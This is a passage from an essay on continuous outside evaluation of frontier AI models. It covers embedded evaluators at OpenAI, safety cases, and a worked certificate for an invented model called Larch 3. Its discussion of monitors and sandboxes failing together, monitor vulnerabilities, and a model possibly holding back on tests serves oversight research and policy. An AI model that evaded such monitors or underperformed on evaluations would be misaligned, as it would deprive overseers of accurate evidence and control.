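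The evaluators' publication rights are stronger than their access. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not a finding that is merely unfavourable. Apollo can publish what it learns from employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. Apollo can also tell the public when OpenAI declines to confirm something. Transluce has similar rights to explain how restrictions affected its conclusions, and will report which access requests OpenAI refused.

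The ban on publishing Transluce's results about internal models is a more serious restriction. Outsiders know least about internal use, and developers found some of the worst behaviour of 2026 there. Transluce will give its complete findings to the Safety and Security Committee, an independent oversight committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so they can still affect decisions. But the public cannot judge whether the committee responded adequately.

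The groups also differ in their independence. Transluce accepts no payment from OpenAI, but OpenAI provides computing resources and office space and approves the staff Transluce sends. Mowshowitz thinks Goodfire's role looks more like contract work. He also cites a report by The Information that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire had turned it down. The refusal suggests that Goodfire values its independence, but the possibility of such a large sale could still give it a reason to please OpenAI. OpenAI's protocols include disclosure of conflicts of interest and cooling-off periods.

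### Safety cases and staged safeguards

A safety case would give embedded assessors something definite to check. It is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. For a training run, the argument might be that the model cannot reach the internet, that monitors would notice an attempt, and that staff could stop the run in time. The developer would support each claim with tests, and an assessor could challenge any of them.

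This structure makes it easier to see what a capability jump affects. If a new model is much better at hacking, the evidence that it cannot reach the internet may no longer hold. The safety case then depends more on the rest of the argument, which may be weaker than it looked. Suppose the sandbox fails 10% of the time and the monitor fails 20% of the time. Both fail together 2% of the time if the failures are independent, but could do so up to 10% of the time if the same trick defeats both. Srivastava therefore recommends assuming the higher figure unless a test has shown that the safeguards fail independently.

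In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. OpenAI called full safety cases a "north star" that it had not yet reached. It acknowledged that making them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power is hard because new complexity emerges at each level of AI capability.

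OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* divides a model's life into three stages. During research, OpenAI keeps the model in an isolated environment. When staff begin to use it, the company tests the model's alignment and monitors it closely. After release, safeguards must also handle misuse by customers. A model that behaves well in isolation has not yet faced such misuse, so each stage needs its own evidence.

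New evidence can also change a judgement within a stage. In August, OpenAI warned that Astra's hacking ability might be critical. It then ran further tests, and on September 1 its *Path to Astra* confirmed that the ability was critical. The first judgement, though uncertain, was useful because it gave OpenAI a reason to strengthen its safeguards before the tests were finished.

### A certificate for an invented model

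The following example combines these proposals. An invented company wants to release a model called Larch 3. Its policy requires stronger safeguards for any model that can solve at least half of a certain class of hacking tasks. An outside assessor issues this certificate:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| System | Larch 3, snapshot of February 12, 2027, with the company's own scaffold, web search and a tool for running code |
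| Valid | March 1 to May 30, 2027 |
| Permitted | Use by customers through the company's service, and by staff under monitoring |
| Not permitted | Fine-tuning by customers, or publication of the weights |
| Claim | Larch 3 solves fewer than half of the hacking tasks |
| Evidence | 20 of 100 tasks solved, with up to 50 million tokens each |
| Assumptions | No available scaffold works much better than the one tested; the model did not hold back; monitors catch at least 80% of planted attacks |
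| Triggers for a new assessment | A new snapshot or tool; an outside scaffold that raises the score by a quarter; a serious incident; a monitor that fails its monthly challenge |
| Power to suspend | The company's head of safety or the lead assessor, for 14 days; after that, the board's safety committee |

The 90-day limit and the monthly challenge follow Srivastava's suggestions for the most serious risks. The power to suspend goes beyond current practice. Transluce's published terms let its staff take a concern to OpenAI's executives and the oversight committee, but mention no power to stop anything.

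If the tasks are a fair sample of their class, a score of 20 out of 100 gives a 95% confidence interval of 13% to 29% for the true success rate. The top of that range is well below 50%, so the claim still holds.

On April 10, an outside developer publishes a free scaffold. The company finds it two days later in a routine search, and the assessors run the same 100 tasks again. Larch 3 now solves 40. Its weights have not changed, and its score is still below the limit. But a score of 40 out of 100 is compatible with a true rate of 30% to just over 50%, so the assessors can no longer support the claim. They then proceed as follows:

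1. The lead assessor suspends the certificate and publishes the reason. The evidence about the physical security of the weights remains valid because it does not depend on the scaffold.
2. The company begins to block requests for attack code, which it had only recorded until then, and switches off long-running agents. Ordinary conversations continue. Limiting the model to 5% of customers would not be enough, because Srivastava's rules require a restriction to block the route to harm, not just to reduce the number of people who could take it.
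3. Testers spend the next 14 days running 400 new tasks with the new scaffold, while other staff try to break the new safeguards. Larch 3 solves 160 tasks, which narrows the range to between 35% and 45%.
4. The board's committee decides what to do. The claim holds again, but a further improvement of only a quarter would bring the success rate to 50%, and one free scaffold has just doubled it. The committee therefore makes the stronger safeguards permanent.
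5. The assessor issues a new certificate with a new end date and adds the new scaffold to the standard test.

The original certificate was unreliable for two days before the company noticed. With an end date but no triggers, it could have stayed in force for another 48 days, and a permanent certificate would have stayed in force indefinitely. But if criminals had built the scaffold and kept it secret, no trigger would have fired, and the review at the end of May would have helped only if the testers had independently found a method that worked about as well.

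### Cost, independence and moving standards

Continuous assessment needs money and skilled people. METR (2025) estimated that each of its main areas of work could make good use of about $5 million in 2026, a tenth of the estimated cost of the computing used to train GPT-4. Money is therefore unlikely to be the main constraint for the largest developers, but a shortage of skilled people may be. If twelve companies each hosted a team as large as Apollo's all year, they would need 72 specialists. Brundage and colleagues want cooling-off periods for people who move between companies and auditors, which would protect independence but make the shortage worse.

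Some checks don't need a large permanent team. METR needed only one person and three weeks to find new vulnerabilities in Anthropic's monitoring. Software can do much of the monitoring, and records of what each test depends on could prevent unnecessary retests. Charnock and colleagues also suggest standard contracts and a dedicated contact at each company. But neither software nor standard contracts can replace an expert who looks for abilities nobody has thought to test.

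Another objection is that assessors who work alongside a company's staff for years may grow too sympathetic to them. METR's account of its pilot shows that such pressure exists even without a permanent office at the company. Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors disclose their financial ties and work under standard terms, so that companies cannot shop around for a lenient one. They also want a separate body that can revoke an auditor's accreditation. A legal right of access would also help, because an assessor who does not need the company's permission has less reason to fear angering it. Illinois will require audits from 2028, but the company will still hire the auditor.

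Standards also change as tests saturate and elicitation improves. A company could fairly complain if its model passed in March and failed a harder test in June. To tell whether the model or the test has changed, assessors can run the old model on the new test too. If both models show more capability than the old test suggested, the test has improved; if only the new model does, the model has. But having passed the earlier test doesn't make a model that fails the better one any safer. It may be fair to give the company time to respond, but that doesn't justify keeping the old certificate.

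The promise of later checks may also tempt developers to release a model early and repair it afterwards. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI's principles for outside assessors include time to fix problems before publication. This is sensible for a security flaw that attackers could copy, but customers may keep using a model with a known problem in the meantime. One protection is to require a valid certificate before release and to treat unresolved claims as failures. Continuous evaluation then adds to the first test instead of replacing it.

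### The case for a fixed gate

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, it cannot undo the release. Anyone can copy the weights, remove the safeguards and fine-tune the model. The developer cannot monitor, repair or recall those copies, which will keep working even if the model's certificate expires.

The test before publication therefore has to allow for everything that people will learn to do with the weights later. Suppose that each year, better scaffolds and cheaper tokens double the length of the hacking tasks a fixed model can complete. A 90-day certificate for a hosted model has to allow for growth of about 19%. If people will use the published weights for three years, the developer needs an eightfold margin. Nobody can confidently forecast scaffolds three years ahead, so the margin should arguably be larger.

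A one-off evaluation before release is also easier to enforce. A court can establish whether a company had the required certificate on the day of release. Continuous evaluation produces many smaller decisions, such as whether a change was major or a claim is still unresolved, and a company with good lawyers can dispute each one. A regulator may also find it much easier to refuse permission than to withdraw it. A delay before release mainly costs the company future income, but a suspension afterwards would harm customers who have built products around the model and did nothing wrong.

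Clear decisions help buyers too. *Closing the AI Trust Gap* (Papakonstantinou, Canca and colleagues, 2026) compares AI to a market in which buyers cannot tell good products from bad ones and so discount every seller's claims. It cites a survey of 56 venture capital investors in which 73% expected companies with better safety and ethics practices to be more successful, but only 14% rated their own ability to assess the risks as good. Such investors can use a certificate more easily than a stream of test results, but Papakonstantinou and colleagues also want evidence from real use.

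These arguments justify a strict gate before any irreversible step, but not relying on its result forever. For a model that a company runs on its own computers, a gate can give a clear result on the day of release, and the certificate's end date and triggers can be just as clear. A company that fails to renew its certificate has broken a rule, and a court can check this as easily as whether the model passed the gate.

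If a developer plans to publish a model's weights, most of the continuous evaluation has to happen before publication. The developer could first offer the model through its own service for some months, monitor its use, and invite outsiders to build scaffolds for it. This would reveal some of what people can do with the model while the developer could still withdraw it. Tests after publication would still be useful for warning defenders which software to repair, but the developer could no longer control who uses the model.

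### Models that learn during use

A certificate applies to a particular system, but some systems change from day to day. A model might keep notes on its past work or update its weights from new experience. If 10,000 customers each have a copy that learns from their work, the company soon has 10,000 different systems, most of them untested.

Srivastava's records include the contents of a system's memory, so every new memory is technically a change. Treating each one as a patch avoids constant retesting, but Srivastava acknowledges that the method does not model the combined effect of many small changes. Suppose that Larch 3 learned every night and that each update raised its score on the hacking tasks by 1% of its previous value. No single update would attract attention, but after 70 nights a score of 20% would have doubled to 40%, and by the end of the 90-day certificate it would be 49%.

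The developer can catch this by comparing each new version with the certified one instead of with the previous night's. If the certificate allowed a total increase of 25%, the learning model would reach that limit on the 23rd night. The company would then have to stop the updates or restore an earlier snapshot until the assessors had tested the new version.

With separate copies, testers would have to test a sample. If one copy in 1,000 had learned something dangerous, a random sample of 100 would have less than a 10% chance of including such a copy. The company could improve the odds by choosing the copies that had changed most, or those that had worked on computer security.

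An assessor would have to certify such a system's learning process: what the system may learn from, how far it may change, how often the company tests it, and whether the company can undo an update. Like the FDA's plans for medical software, the certificate would cover only foreseen changes. When other changes occur, limits on the system's tools and permissions would matter more than any past test score, because they could still restrict the use of an ability that nobody had measured.
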